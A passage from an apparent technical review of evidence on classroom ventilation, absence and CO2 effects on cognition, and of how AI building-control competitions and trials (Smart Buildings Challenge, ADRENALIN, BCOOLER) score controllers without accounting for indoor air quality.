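The third result is the most troubling. Respiratory illness accounted for only 0.68 of the roughly eight days that an average student missed each year, while 54 percent of absences had no stated reason. Renovation seems to have reduced recorded respiratory absence by about 0.2 days per student, but a small shift in how often parents named the illness could produce the same reduction. Haverinen-Shaughnessy and colleagues correctly argue that total absence reflects the school environment poorly because it includes family events and appointments, but this does not rule out a change in reporting.

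### Air cleaners in classrooms

Portable air cleaners with high-efficiency (HEPA) filters allow a better test of the infection pathway, because they remove particles but few gases, and researchers can randomly assign them to classrooms. If the cleaners reduce absence, airborne particles are probably part of the cause. If they do not, outdoor air may help by diluting gases, or its benefit may be smaller than the observational studies suggest.

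The most precise result is from Los Angeles, where Vieira, Bartell and colleagues (2025), in *HIFIVE*, put air cleaners in 435 classrooms in 17 elementary schools. Half had real filters in the first year and sham filters in the second, and the others had the reverse. The real filters lowered fine-particle levels by 40 to 50 percent, but attendance was the same with real and sham filters (ratio 1.000, 95 percent confidence interval 0.997 to 1.003).

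That interval is wider when expressed as a relative change in absence, because far fewer students are absent than present. If 5 percent of students are away on an average day, a 0.3 percent change in attendance is a change of almost 6 percent in absence. The trial therefore rules out a large reduction in absence but not one of a few percent. The classrooms' ventilation systems also already had good filters, which left less for the air cleaners to remove.

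In the Nebraska study, Lau and colleagues also assigned air cleaners at random, with fan-only units as controls. The cleaners could deliver about 145 to 165 L/s of filtered air, or 7 to 8 L/s per child in a class of 20. The filters had no significant effect on illness absence over the whole year. The fall estimates were not significant either, although the report's abstract says that the filters reduced absence in the fall and spring. In one fall model, estimated absence with the plain HEPA filter was 7 percent lower, with an interval from 29 percent lower to 22 percent higher.

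Two smaller studies suggest a benefit. *The effect of air purifiers in schools* describes a randomized trial in five primary schools in Milan. According to Julin and colleagues, absence fell by 0.7 percentage points, or 12.5 percent, a result significant only at the 10 percent level. The Los Angeles result rules out a reduction that large, at least where the air is already well filtered. In Switzerland, *Air Cleaners and Respiratory Infections in Schools* reports 13 absences for respiratory infection with cleaners running and 22 without. The adjusted risk with cleaners was 0.73 times the risk without them, but the 95 percent interval, from 0.44 to 1.18, includes 1, which would mean no effect.

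The trial in Bradford, England, has attracted more attention than its published results justify. *Class-ACT*, a 2023 conference abstract by Noakes, Burridge and colleagues, describes a plan to give 30 primary schools HEPA cleaners, ultraviolet units or neither. The researchers dropped the ultraviolet arm for lack of guidance on using the devices in schools. The HEPA cleaners reduced particle levels by 48 percent, and the researchers expected to present the absence results at the conference. *Air Filtration*, a leaflet from the teachers' union NASUWT, cites a report for a parliamentary group that found "significantly lower absence rates", but the leaflet gives no figure. In July 2026 Julin and colleagues still described the trial's findings as unpublished.

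### Why a dashboard would miss it

The great advantage of absence as an outcome is that schools and employers already record it. Julin and colleagues asked the guardians of 114 Norwegian students for consent and questionnaires, and got them from 23. Class-level absence records from the municipality needed no consent, although teachers filled them in inconsistently. In Los Angeles, a survey of asthma symptoms enrolled only 20 children, while the attendance analysis covered 639 classroom-years.

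Absence data are noisy, so a small rise in illness is harder to see than the energy saving. Suppose a controller cuts ventilation for a class of 27 children from 7.1 to 4 L/s per person on a day when it is 20 K colder outside than inside. This saves up to 2 kW of heating, or 12 kWh over a six-hour day, and the saving appears on the energy dashboard that afternoon. By the combined California estimate, illness absence rises by about 5 percent. If 2.36 percent of the class are absent with illness on an average day, that means one extra sick day every six weeks or so, on top of the 20 expected anyway.

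A standard formula gives the amount of data needed to detect such a change:

N = 31.4 × (σ / δ)²

N is the total number of classroom-days, split equally between the higher and lower ventilation rates. σ is the standard deviation of daily illness absence, which was 3.3 percentage points in California, and δ is the difference to be detected. The factor of 31.4 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of δ at the usual 5 percent significance level. For a 5 percent change, δ is 0.118 percentage points.

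| Relative change in illness absence | Classroom-days needed | Time for a school with 20 classrooms |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 150,000 | 43 years |
| 5% | 25,000 | 7 years |
| 10% | 6,100 | 1.7 years |
| 35% | 500 | 5 weeks |

A school could detect an effect as large as the one at Polaroid within a term, but detecting an effect of a few percent would take longer than its ventilation system lasts.

Even these numbers understate the data needed, because they are calculated as if every classroom-day were independent. A child with influenza is away for several days, and an outbreak empties many classrooms at once. If the weekly ventilation averages in California had a standard deviation of about 4 L/s per person, the confidence interval that Mendell and colleagues report is roughly three times as wide as independent days would give. Detecting a 5 percent change would then take about nine times as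 much data, or some 225,000 classroom-days.

Infections also affect attendance only after a delay. Typical incubation periods for respiratory viruses range from two to ten days, and a child infected at school may pass the virus to a classmate who falls ill the week after. A controller that adjusts the damper every 15 minutes makes 672 decisions in a week, and no one can tell from the attendance register which of them affected absence. Anyone who includes absence in a controller's objective has to get the effect of ventilation from research, because it cannot be learned from the building's own records in time.

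A large school district could measure the effect of ventilation on absence itself. A thousand classrooms provide 180,000 classroom-days in a school year, so a 5 percent change might be detectable in about one and a quarter school years. The district would have to randomly choose which schools got more outdoor air. Otherwise the effects of weather, building age and family habits would again be hard to separate from the effect of ventilation.

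## Ventilation and cognition: experiments that disagree

Hardly anyone records how well office workers think, so most of the evidence on how indoor air affects thinking comes from experiments in which volunteers take tests in a closed room. Two well-known studies found that ordinary indoor levels of CO2 severely impaired decision-making. Most later experiments at similar levels, including two that used the same test, found little or no effect.

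People often confuse whether CO2 itself impairs thinking at indoor levels with whether low ventilation does so in some other way, such as through warmth or the other gases that people and furniture give off. The difference matters for a controller that relies on a CO2 sensor, because if other pollutants cause the harm, removing only CO2 from the air would improve the sensor's reading without helping the occupants.

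### Large effects on a management simulation

Satish, Mendell and colleagues (2012), in *Is CO2 an Indoor Pollutant?*, addressed the first question by holding ventilation at about 25 L/s per person and adding pure CO2 from a cylinder. Their 22 participants, mostly university students, spent two and a half hours at each of three levels (600, 1,000 and 2,500 ppm) on the same day. Six groups each followed a different one of the six possible orders, so practice and tiredness should have affected each level about equally. Neither the participants nor the person giving the test knew the CO2 level.

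The test was the Strategic Management Simulation (SMS), in which people respond to events such as fires, floods and a labour dispute by choosing actions from a menu. It lasts about an hour and a half, and participants decide when to act. Software calculates nine scores, including initiative, use of information and strategy.

Seven of the nine scores fell as CO2 rose. They were 11 to 23 percent lower at 1,000 ppm than at 600 ppm, and 44 to 94 percent lower at 2,500 ppm. One score, for focused activity, rose 20 percent at 2,500 ppm. Satish and colleagues suggested this was a bad sign, because people who have mild head injuries or are under the influence of alcohol also tend to concentrate on details and lose sight of the whole. They wrote that some of the effects at 2,500 ppm were so large "as to almost defy credibility", and asked others to repeat the experiment.

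Satish and colleagues could not explain how CO2 would affect cognition. The body keeps blood CO2 steady by adjusting its breathing. Exhaled breath contains so much CO2 that someone who moves from air with 600 ppm to 2,500 ppm needs to breathe only about 5 percent more to compensate. They also cite an experiment that varied blood CO2 within its normal range while preventing volunteers from compensating. The volunteers' brain waves changed, but their alertness and cognitive performance did not.

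In *Associations of Cognitive Function Scores with Carbon Dioxide* (2015), Allen, MacNaughton and colleagues then gave the SMS to 24 architects, engineers, managers and other employees who worked in a laboratory office in Syracuse, New York, for six days. On two days the researchers added pure CO2, and on one day they hid sources of volatile organic compounds (VOCs), such as cleaning wipes and marker pens, in the floor vents. The last column gives the average score relative to the day with VOCs.

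| Day | Outdoor air (L/s per person) | CO2 (ppm) | What the researchers added | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 590 | nothing | 1.99 |
| 2 | 19 | 930 | CO2 | 1.69 |
| 3 | 19 | 1,410 | CO2 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 9 | 930 (afternoon) | nothing | 1.61 |
| 5 | 9 | 950 | VOCs | 1.00 |
| 6 | 19 | 490 | nothing | 2.03 |

Compared with the average of days 1 and 6, scores were about 15 percent lower at 930 ppm and 50 percent lower at 1,410 ppm. Day 2 had twice as much outdoor air as day 4 but the same CO2 level at the time of the test, and the scores differed by only 5 percent, which was not statistically significant. Taken at face value, this means that extra outdoor air helped almost entirely by diluting CO2. But Allen and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate an 18 percent gain from doubling the outdoor air after accounting for CO2 and VOCs.

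A serious weakness is that all 24 people had the same conditions on the same day. If the day 3 simulation was harder, or something else distracted people that day, the result would look like an effect of CO2. Scores on days 1 and 6 were almost identical, which suggests that practice made little difference, but Allen and colleagues did not repeat either low-scoring day.

Their model also explained 81 percent of the variation in average scores. They take this to mean that sleep, mood, diet and everything else about a person's day account for only the remaining 19 percent, which is hard to believe for a test of strategic thinking.

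### Experiments that found little or no effect

Zhang, Wargocki and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Exposure to Carbon Dioxide and Bioeffluents on Perceived Air Quality*, most directly separated the effects of pure CO2 from those of bioeffluents, the gases that people give off through their breath and skin. In three sessions of more than four hours each, 25 people had plenty of outdoor air, and in two of these the researchers added pure CO2 to reach 1,000 or 3,000 ppm. In two other sessions, they reduced the outdoor air until the participants' breath brought CO2 to the same two levels. Pure CO2 had no significant effect on symptoms or on any of the cognitive tests, even at 3,000 ppm.

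These were conventional tests, such as adding numbers, so they might have missed what the SMS detects. Two later studies used the SMS. In *Acute Exposure to Low-to-Moderate Carbon Dioxide Levels and Submariner Decision Making* (Rodeheffer, Chabal and colleagues, 2018), 36 US Navy submariners took it at carbon dioxide levels of 600, 2,500 or 15,000 ppm, with 12 men at each level. None of the nine scores differed significantly among the three groups.

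In *Effects of acute exposures to carbon dioxide on decision making and cognition*, Scully, Basner and colleagues (2019) tested 22 people at NASA's Johnson Space Center whom they considered similar to astronauts. Everyone took the SMS at CO2 levels of 600, 1,200, 2,500 and 5,000 ppm. Eight of the nine scores were significantly lower at 1,200 ppm than at 600 ppm, but most had recovered at the two higher levels. Average strategy scores differ across the three SMS experiments.

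| CO2 (ppm) | Students (Satish and colleagues) | Submariners (Rodeheffer and colleagues) | Astronaut-like subjects (Scully and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 27.2 | 16.6 | 21.5 |
| 1,000 or 1,200 | 24.0 | – | 15.4 |
| 2,500 | 1.7 | 16.1 | 22.1 |
| 5,000 | – | – | 20.8 |
| 15,000 | – | 16.0 | – |

The dip at 1,200 ppm is odd, because a gas that impairs thinking at that level should not become harmless at four times the concentration. Scully and colleagues considered whether other pollutants caused the dip and higher CO2 levels offset it by stimulating the nervous system, but they thought it more likely that the participants were under some unnoticed stress. All nine scores come from a single run of the simulation, so one bad session can lower most of them together. Participants also took ten shorter tests designed for astronauts, and they did slightly worse on these at 1,200 ppm too,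 but not significantly.

Newer experiments with pure CO2 also found no harm. *Cognition, Economic Decision-Making, and Physiological Response to Indoor Carbon Dioxide* (working paper 2024, journal publication 2025) reports no significant difference in 20 office workers' thinking or economic decisions between eight hours at 900 ppm and eight at 3,000 ppm. At University College London, Chen tested 69 students, one at a time, at 600, 1,500 and 2,100 ppm. They made no more errors at the higher levels and responded slightly faster on two of the ten tests, though with 20 outcomes, one or two such differences could easily be chance.

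Chen also tabulates 13 earlier experiments with pure CO2, not counting those on submariners and astronaut-like subjects. Eight found some harm, but only three found it at 2,500 ppm or below. Two of these are the studies by Satish and Allen and their colleagues. In the third, also led by Allen, examiners rated 30 pilots in a flight simulator. The other five reported significant effects only at 3,500 ppm or more. A study of 24 workers found none even at 20,000 ppm.

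### Why the results might differ

The choice of test explains at most part of the pattern. Young, Parikh and colleagues (2024), in *Home indoor air quality and cognitive function over one year*, cite a meta-analysis of 15 experiments that found larger effects of pure CO2 on complex tasks than on simple ones. This could explain why an effect appears in a management simulation but not in adding numbers. But the submariners took the same simulation at six times the highest CO2 level that Satish and colleagues used, and their performance did not decline.

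Chance variation in a small sample can't explain the original result either. Satish and colleagues compared each student's scores across conditions, and the average strategy score fell from 27.2 to 1.7, with little variation between students. The effect was either real for those students or caused by a flaw in the experiment.

The later studies' small samples limit what they can rule out. Rodeheffer and colleagues calculate that they would have needed between 171 and 9,627 people per group to detect differences as small as the ones they saw. Still, 12 per group were enough to detect the largest of the earlier effects. A rough 95 percent interval for the change in the submariners' strategy score at 2,500 ppm runs from about 60 percent lower to 55 percent higher, which excludes a fall of 94 percent. It does not exclude a fall of 10 or 20 percent, and nobody tested the submariners near 1,000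 ppm.

Submariners may tolerate CO2 unusually well, because they live with 2,000 to 5,000 ppm for weeks at a time and the Navy selects them for performing under stress. Rodeheffer and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, since ordinary students and middle-aged adults have also shown no effect. They also describe a 1953 Navy experiment in which 23 people spent 42 days in a submarine at 15,000 ppm without any decline in problem solving or alertness.

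Neither blinding nor the source of the CO2 distinguishes the two sets of results. Participants did not know the CO2 level in any of the three SMS experiments in the table or in Allen and colleagues' study. Satish and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Chen all used pure CO2 with generous ventilation, and their participants were mainly or entirely students or other young adults.

The remaining possible explanation is the scoring. The SMS is a commercial product, and Rodeheffer and colleagues list as a limitation of their study that researchers can't easily find out how the software calculates the scores. Even at 600 ppm, the average score for information search was 20.4 among the students, 9.1 among the submariners and 5.4 among the astronaut-like subjects. Scully and colleagues consider whether the groups make decisions differently, but a change in the software or the scenarios could also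 explain the gap. Who ran the test probably doesn't explain it, since Satish is also an author of both the Syracuse and the NASA studies.

None of these explanations accounts for every result. The original effects would also be hard to overlook in daily life. *Indoor Air Quality in Naturally Ventilated Primary Schools* (Honan, Gallagher and colleagues, 2024) reports a median of 1,487 ppm across 2,444 classrooms. If Allen and colleagues were right, a person who moved from a well-ventilated room to a typical classroom in this study would score half as high. Satish and colleagues reply that people might not recognize such impairment, which is possible for a small decline but not very plausible for a near-total loss of strategic thinking.

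CO2 itself therefore probably has little or no effect on thinking below about 2,500 ppm, though the experiments can't exclude an effect of a few percent. ASHRAE similarly called the evidence for direct effects on learning and work inconsistent in its 2022 position document on indoor CO2, and said it did not justify changing ventilation standards. ASHRAE revised the document in February 2025, and the new version expires in February 2028.

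### Other pollutants, warmth and stuffiness

The evidence that low ventilation impairs thinking through something other than CO2 is somewhat stronger. When Zhang and colleagues let participants' own breath raise CO2 to 3,000 ppm, the participants reported more headache, fatigue, sleepiness and difficulty thinking clearly. They also added numbers more slowly and did worse on two other tests. Pure CO2 at the same concentration had none of these effects, so something else in the stale air was probably responsible.

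The participants also rated that air as worse, so they may have guessed which condition they were in. Nobody can smell pure CO2 at these levels, but people notice body odour, and someone who expects a stuffy room to be tiring may try less hard. Whether the gases or this expectation affected performance hardly matters to an employer, because office workers notice stuffy air too. It would matter to an engineer who planned to remove the odour and leave the other gases.

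According to Scully and colleagues, the outdoor air rate in that session was only about 1.8 L/s per person. That is below even the old American minimum of 2.5 L/s, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effects of a cut from 10 to 5 L/s. *On the Development of Health-Based Ventilation Guidelines* proposes a base rate of 4 L/s per person, which corresponds to about 1,500 ppm, and concludes that bioeffluents pose no elevated health risk at that rate. It also notes that there is very little evidence about the effects of bioeffluents on people, apart from their smell.

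The submariners' results are evidence against a large effect of bioeffluents. Rodeheffer and colleagues reached higher levels of CO2 by supplying less fresh air, which also raised the humidity from 39 percent at 600 ppm to 78 percent at 15,000 ppm. The men at the higher levels were therefore exposed to more bioeffluents, but they scored as well as the others. However, the exposure lasted only about two hours, compared with more than four in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues.

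VOCs from products may also lower cognitive scores. On Allen and colleagues' fifth day, outdoor air and CO2 were about the same as on the fourth, but the average score was 38 percent lower. Two solvents, 2-propanol and heptane, made up about nine tenths of the VOCs they measured that day. This result deserves the same caution as their CO2 result because both come from the same test, with only one day per condition. Keeping these products out of a building may be cheaper than diluting their emissions.

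Reviews also suggest that ventilation matters more than CO2 alone. Du (2020) examined 37 studies of CO2 and cognitive performance. According to Young and colleagues, the evidence was more consistent when researchers raised CO2 by reducing ventilation than when they injected the pure gas. We would expect this pattern if CO2 were mainly a proxy for other pollutants.

Temperature can matter more than ventilation or CO2. *Reduced cognitive function during a heat wave among residents of non-air-conditioned buildings*, a study of young adults in the summer of 2016, found that those without air conditioning did worse on cognitive tests, although the air-conditioned rooms had significantly more CO2 at night. Young and colleagues followed people working from home for a year and found that performance declined when rooms were too warm or too cool. If a controller lets a room overheat while restricting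 outdoor air, the heat could therefore cause harm that someone relying on a CO2 sensor would wrongly attribute to stale air.

More outdoor air doesn't always help people think, because it can bring in fine particles (PM2.5). In the chamber experiment reported in *Short-term indoor fine particulate matter exposure impedes cognitive performance*, adults did worse on several kinds of cognitive test at about 31 micrograms of PM2.5 per cubic metre, a level that opening a damper on a smoky day could produce indoors.

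### Offices and classrooms

Field studies follow people working in ordinary indoor air, but they can't separate the effects of CO2 from those of everything that rises with it. Cedeño Laurent, MacNaughton and colleagues (2021) followed office workers in six countries for a year. Higher levels of both CO2 and PM2.5 were associated with worse results on short cognitive tests. Harvard Healthy Buildings' *Impacts of Indoor Air Quality on Cognitive Function* presents this as a further reason to ventilate and filter beyond current minimums. Young, who worked on the study, and her colleagues acknowledge that CO2 may only have been a proxy for the true cause.

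In one study of people working from home, higher CO2 was associated with slightly worse performance on one test, but the result was not significant (p = 0.09). Most of the readings were below 640 ppm, so the study had little chance of finding an effect of poor ventilation.

Dedesko, Pendleton and Young (2025), in *Associations between indoor air exposures and cognitive test scores among university students*, tested 54 graduate students on their phones after lectures. Students scored lower after lectures with higher CO2, which ranged from about 440 to 1,630 ppm, and the association was strongest for the peak level. But CO2 rises highest in long, crowded lectures, which may tire or distract students regardless of air quality. Dedesko and colleagues say their results do not establish causation.

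Studies in schools can measure a more important outcome, standardized test results. *Simulation study for natural ventilation retrofitting techniques in educational classrooms* (Ma'bdeh, Al-Zghoul and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier study of classrooms with 0.9 to 7.1 L/s of outdoor air per person. Each additional L/s per person was associated with a 2.9 percent increase in the proportion of students who passed in mathematics (95 percent confidence interval, 0.9 to 4.8) and a 2.7 percent increase in reading (0.5 to 4.9). If ventilation caused this, a controller that cut a classroom from 7 to 4 L/s per person would reduce the proportion passing in mathematics by almost 9 percent.

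That would be a large loss in exchange for about 12 kWh of heat on a cold day, but as with absence, differences between schools may explain some of the association. Some of the benefit could also come from better attendance, since healthier children miss fewer lessons. If so, a designer who counted both test scores and absences in full would count some of the harm twice.

*The relationships between classroom air quality and children's performance in school* (Wargocki, 2020) combines 20 studies with 15,000 students and predicts significant gains in schoolwork from better ventilation. Combining many studies makes it less likely that all their results are due to chance, but it doesn't remove any bias they share.

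### What a controller's designer should do with this

Even a tiny drop in cognitive performance could outweigh the energy savings. On the cold day in the earlier example, cutting outdoor air from 10 to 5 L/s per person saves about one kilowatt-hour over eight hours, or ten cents. If a day's work is worth $320, Polaroid's figure for the cost of a day of sick leave, a 0.03 percent drop in performance would cancel the saving. None of these experiments could detect a change that small.

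Allen and colleagues report one of the larger published estimates, a 21 percent decrease in scores associated with each additional 400 ppm of CO2. The same cut in outdoor air adds about 520 ppm, which would lower scores by 27 percent at that rate. If people's work declined as much as their scores, the loss would be about $87 per person a day, or roughly 900 times the value of the energy saved. A controller with this estimate in its objective would ventilate as much as the equipment allowed on almost every day of the year. Zhang and colleagues' result for pure CO2 would make the cognitive term in the objective zero.

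Cognition should therefore carry less weight than infection or absence. The mechanism of infection is well understood, even if the share of infections that ventilation prevents is uncertain, and the absence studies at least measure an outcome that schools and employers care about directly. Researchers disagree about whether the effect on cognition exists at ordinary ventilation rates, and they have not identified the pollutant responsible.

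A reasonable designer would leave CO2's direct effect on cognition out of the controller's objective and treat the evidence on stale air as one more reason not to let outdoor air fall to 1 or 2 L/s per person. The evidence on adults is too weak to settle the choice between 5 and 10 L/s. The evidence deserves somewhat more weight in classrooms, because ventilation rates there are often low and a child who learns less may not be able to catch up later.

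## The Smart Buildings Challenge of 2026 and what controllers are scored on

The Smart Buildings Challenge, a competition that runs until January 2027, penalizes building controllers when occupied rooms get too hot or too cold. Its organizers also call this part of the score "productivity", because temperature affects how well people work. The score does not account for stale air, although the controllers set the fans, dampers and share of air the building recirculates.

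### The task and the score

NeurIPS (2026), a large machine learning conference, selected the challenge as one of its 16 competitions for the year. Goldfeder, Rai and colleagues (2026) write in *The Smart Buildings Challenge* that most building controllers work well only in the building they were developed for. The organizers want a single controller that can run an unfamiliar building from its floor plan and equipment list, so that thousands of buildings could use it.

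Entrants get six simulated buildings to train on, each with weather from five places. The organizers then test every entry on six new buildings, each in five new climates. Each of these 30 tests lasts 30 simulated days, and the controller makes a new decision every five minutes.

An air handler is a unit with a fan and coils that supplies air to a group of zones, here at most ten. For each air handler, the controller sets the supply air temperature, the duct pressure (which governs how much air the fan moves) and the recirculation share, and it can switch the unit off. In each zone it sets a damper and a valve for reheating the incoming air. Averaged over all the time steps, the loss is

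loss = 0.6 × discomfort + 0.2 × energy cost + 0.2 × carbon emissions,

and the lowest loss wins. Discomfort is zero while every occupied zone stays within its temperature band. It grows in proportion to the deviation up to 5 K outside the band, and faster beyond that. Zones with more people count for more, and empty zones do not count. Energy use raises both of the other terms.

Once a controller keeps temperatures within the band, almost all of its remaining loss comes from energy. For the challenge, Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026) built an MPC controller that treats the temperature band as a hard limit (*Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*). Energy and carbon made up 98 percent of its loss on the 30 training scenarios, so an entrant with such a controller can improve noticeably only by using less energy.

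### No CO2 in the readings or the score

The controller receives temperatures, damper positions, airflows, recirculation shares, fan status and occupancy flags, but no reading of CO2 or any other pollutant. The simulator comes from *The Smart Buildings Control Suite* (Goldfeder, Dean and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by many of the same people, and Google publishes its code. It calculates how heat moves through walls and air, and for scoring it has to return zone temperatures, energy use and carbon emissions. Even if the code tracked CO2 somewhere, the controller would not receive that number and the score would not include it.

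The simulator's developers knew about this gap. They call indoor air quality "an important dimension not represented in the 3C Reward", their name for a score made up of comfort, cost and carbon. They suggest two ways of including it, both based on the American standard's minimum for offices. One is to open the outdoor damper whenever the measured outdoor airflow falls below the minimum. The other is to add a term to the reward:

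air-quality term = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(V − V_min)))

V is the outdoor airflow, V_min is the minimum, and λ determines how sharply the term changes. They suggest setting λ between 1 and 10. The six-person test office from earlier sections needs about 66 cfm. With λ at 1 and airflow in cfm, the term is 0.01 at 61 cfm, 0.5 at 66 and 0.99 at 71. It would therefore act almost like a hard limit, with practically no reward for supplying more than the minimum.

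Leaving air quality out of the reward mattered less in the simulator paper, because the controller it demonstrates sets only the temperatures of the hot water and the supply air. Goldfeder and colleagues proposed adding air quality to the reward in the same change that would let controllers set the duct pressure and the outdoor damper. The challenge lets entrants set the duct pressure and the recirculation share, but its score still omits air quality.

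This also goes beyond the earlier projects that Guo and colleagues tabulated, in which none of the controllers that lacked an air-quality term set the outdoor damper.

### What an entrant could cut without losing points

The simulator enforces three ventilation limits. An air handler may recirculate at most 70 percent of its air, each zone damper must stay at least 10 percent open, and duct pressure must not fall below a minimum while the air handler is running. The organizers conclude that controllers cannot rely on shutting off all air to save energy.

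The cap on recirculation is fairly strict. It means that outdoor air makes up at least 30 percent of the supply, while many real buildings hold the outdoor damper only 10 to 20 percent open on a cold day. But none of the limits guarantees a flow of outdoor air per person, which is what protects the occupants. As long as occupied zones stay in their temperature band, an entrant loses no points by reducing:

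- the outdoor share of the supply air, down to 30 percent;
- the supply air to a zone, down to whatever passes through a damper that is 10 percent open at the minimum duct pressure;
- the hours an air handler runs, for which the challenge paper gives no minimum.

If a reduction saves energy, it gains points.

The next table illustrates the possible effect in the six-person office, which normally receives about 28 L/s of air per person. The calculations are for this one real room, with the total supply reduced and the outdoor share kept at 30 percent. They are not results from the challenge.

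| Supply air (share of normal) | Outdoor air (L/s per person) | Steady CO2 (ppm) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.4 | 1,070 |
| 60% | 5.0 | 1,480 |
| 30% | 2.5 | 2,510 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 6,640 |

The office meets the American minimum of about 5 L/s per person only when it gets at least 60 percent of its normal supply. In the last row, the CO2 would take days to level off but would be near 3,000 ppm after eight hours. A damper at 10 percent may not let through a tenth of the air, because the flow also depends on the duct pressure, which the entrant controls too.

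The temperature term partly protects ventilation. Heat reaches a zone only through the supply air, so in very cold weather the controller has to keep air moving, although it can recirculate 70 percent of it. Economizer cooling also gives the controller a reason to bring in outdoor air. The protection is weakest when rooms stay comfortable without heating or cooling, because moving air then uses fan electricity without improving the score.

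One of the four example controllers that the organizers supply switches each air handler on and off like a thermostat. In a real building, a full meeting room at a comfortable temperature would get no mechanical ventilation while the unit was off. This example generally scores worst of the four, so crude on-off control won't win. But the much stronger controller that Chen and colleagues built also considers switching units off. It compares that option with various supply temperatures and economizer settings, then picks the option with the lowest modelled energy and carbon cost that keeps the zones within their temperature band.

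Neither the organizers nor Chen and colleagues report how much outdoor air per person these controllers supply, so there is no evidence yet that entrants have made the simulated air worse. The organizers could easily calculate the outdoor air rate per person, because the simulator already provides each air handler's airflow and recirculation share and uses the number of people in each zone to calculate discomfort. They could publish the rate next to each entry's score without changing the rules.

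### A learned controller that does almost nothing

Li and Zhang (2026), in *Quantifying the Energy Floor*, used an earlier version of the simulator to find the most energy a controller could save. They modeled a two-storey office building in Mountain View, California, with up to about 125 people inside, on a July day with outdoor temperatures between 15 and 20 °C. The controller set the temperatures of the supply air and the hot water, each within a fixed range. Its reward weighted comfort at 0.2, energy cost at 0.4 and carbon at 0.4.

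They compared reinforcement learning controllers with the building's ordinary schedule and with a fixed rule that holds both temperatures at their lowest permitted values all day.

| Controller | Energy cost for the day |
|---|---|
| Ordinary schedule | $41.27 |
| Learned, starting with data from the schedule | $37.18 |
| Learned only from its own experience | $35.57 |
| Lowest permitted settings all day | $35.51 |

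All four kept the occupied zones comfortable. After hours of training, the best learned controller came within 0.2 percent of the cost of doing as little as possible. Russell's warning that optimizers push unconstrained variables to extreme values predicts this result. On such a mild day, nothing in the objective penalized lower settings, so the learned controller lowered them almost to their limits.

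The experiment does not show that saving energy made the air worse, because Li and Zhang did not measure air quality and their controller could not directly control outdoor air. They also tested only one day in one simulated building. They expect that in colder climates the boiler would have to run to keep people comfortable, which would move the best settings away from the minimum.

Electricity accounts for $35.44 of the remaining $35.51, which Li and Zhang attribute to fans and pumps that the controller could not turn off. They conclude that further savings would require on-off control or variable-speed fans. The Smart Buildings Challenge gives entrants control over the on-off switch and the duct pressure, so some of the savings now available come from the equipment that supplies people with air.

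Much of that saving could be harmless. The ordinary schedule treats the building as occupied from 6 a.m. to 7 p.m. If the electrical load is about the same at all hours, turning everything off for the other 11 hours, when hardly anyone is there, would save roughly $16 a day.

Cutting fan power during working hours is riskier, and the possible gain is small. A day of sick leave cost Polaroid $320, nine times the whole building's energy cost on this July day. Even if a controller cut that energy cost to zero, one extra sick day every nine days among the building's 125 occupants would cancel the saving.

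### BOPTEST and the ADRENALIN contest

BOPTEST, a framework for testing different controllers on the same simulated buildings, can report indoor-air discomfort separately from thermal discomfort and energy use. If a controller saved energy by cutting ventilation, anyone comparing the results could see both the energy savings and the decline in air quality, even if air quality was not scored. But an entrant who cared only about winning would ignore the air-quality figure unless it affected the ranking.

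ADRENALIN, a contest with $30,000 in prizes, used BOPTEST in the summer of 2024. It attracted 138 participants, but only 9 percent submitted valid solutions for the final stage, according to *Smart building HVAC control challenge* (2026). Thermal energy costs fell by 36 to 76 percent relative to a baseline controller. The organizers attribute the winners' savings to shifting demand "without compromising occupant comfort".

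A controller can shift demand by, for example, heating a building before electricity gets expensive. This does not require bringing in less outdoor air, so large savings from it are not a sign of poor ventilation. But "occupant comfort" could mean temperature alone or both temperature and air quality, and it is unclear from the organizers' summary of the savings whether the ranking counted indoor-air discomfort.

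### BCOOLER in two real facilities

Live trials matter more than simulated contests for the question of harm, because simulations cannot make anyone ill. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the best-documented trials, which tested a system called BCOOLER. Google and the AI company DeepMind, both owned by Alphabet, developed it with Trane, which makes heating and cooling equipment. BCOOLER ran two chiller plants, which produce cold water for air conditioning. One served several buildings on a university campus, and the other served a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

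Each test lasted three months. At both sites, BCOOLER alternated with Trane's existing rule-based controller, usually a day at a time, and the researchers compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand. BCOOLER used about 9 percent less energy at one site and 13 percent less at the other. Trane had tuned its controller beforehand, so the savings might be larger at an average chiller plant.

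BCOOLER's objective included only the plant's energy use. Everything else that mattered had to be a constraint, with 59 on its actions and 24 on sensor readings. Every five minutes it generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied the action constraints. It predicted the energy use and sensor readings for each, and discarded any combination likely to violate a constraint. From the rest it usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, but sometimes it tried another to learn from the result.

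Luo and colleagues monitored energy use and how often the sensor readings met each constraint. They did not track illness or absence. BCOOLER met the constraints most of the time, about as often as the old controller did, and on that basis the researchers report that occupants were as comfortable as before.

BCOOLER probably had little effect on ventilation, because it controlled chillers, cooling towers and pumps, but not air handlers or outdoor dampers. Its designers mention adequate fresh air as one purpose of a building's heating and cooling system, but other equipment supplied it. BCOOLER is therefore good evidence that an energy-only objective can work when the controller has little influence over the omitted variable, but it provides almost no evidence about a controller that sets how much air is recirculated.

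The trial also showed how hard it is to write down everything that matters. Facility managers could easily recognize an unacceptable situation, but they had never had to list them all in advance. Luo and colleagues drew up the constraints with the managers over many discussions and still had to revise those constraints during the trials.

BCOOLER's developers describe two ways they discovered mistakes in its constraints. Sometimes no combination of settings satisfied all the constraints. At other times, the old controller did something sensible that BCOOLER was not allowed to do. Both methods reveal constraints that are too strict, but they would not reveal a missing constraint on outdoor air, because the controller would save more energy without it.

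### Evidence of harm

None of these studies documents an energy-saving controller harming people's health by reducing ventilation. The Smart Buildings Challenge, ADRENALIN, and Li and Zhang's experiment all used simulated buildings, and BCOOLER did not control outdoor air.

This is only weak evidence that such controllers are safe. If a controller raised illness absence by 5 percent, the increase would be very hard to detect, as the calculation for California's schools showed. Researchers would not detect it in two three-month trials even if they had collected absence records. The reasons for concern are the score, what entrants can control, and the separate evidence that poor ventilation increases infections.

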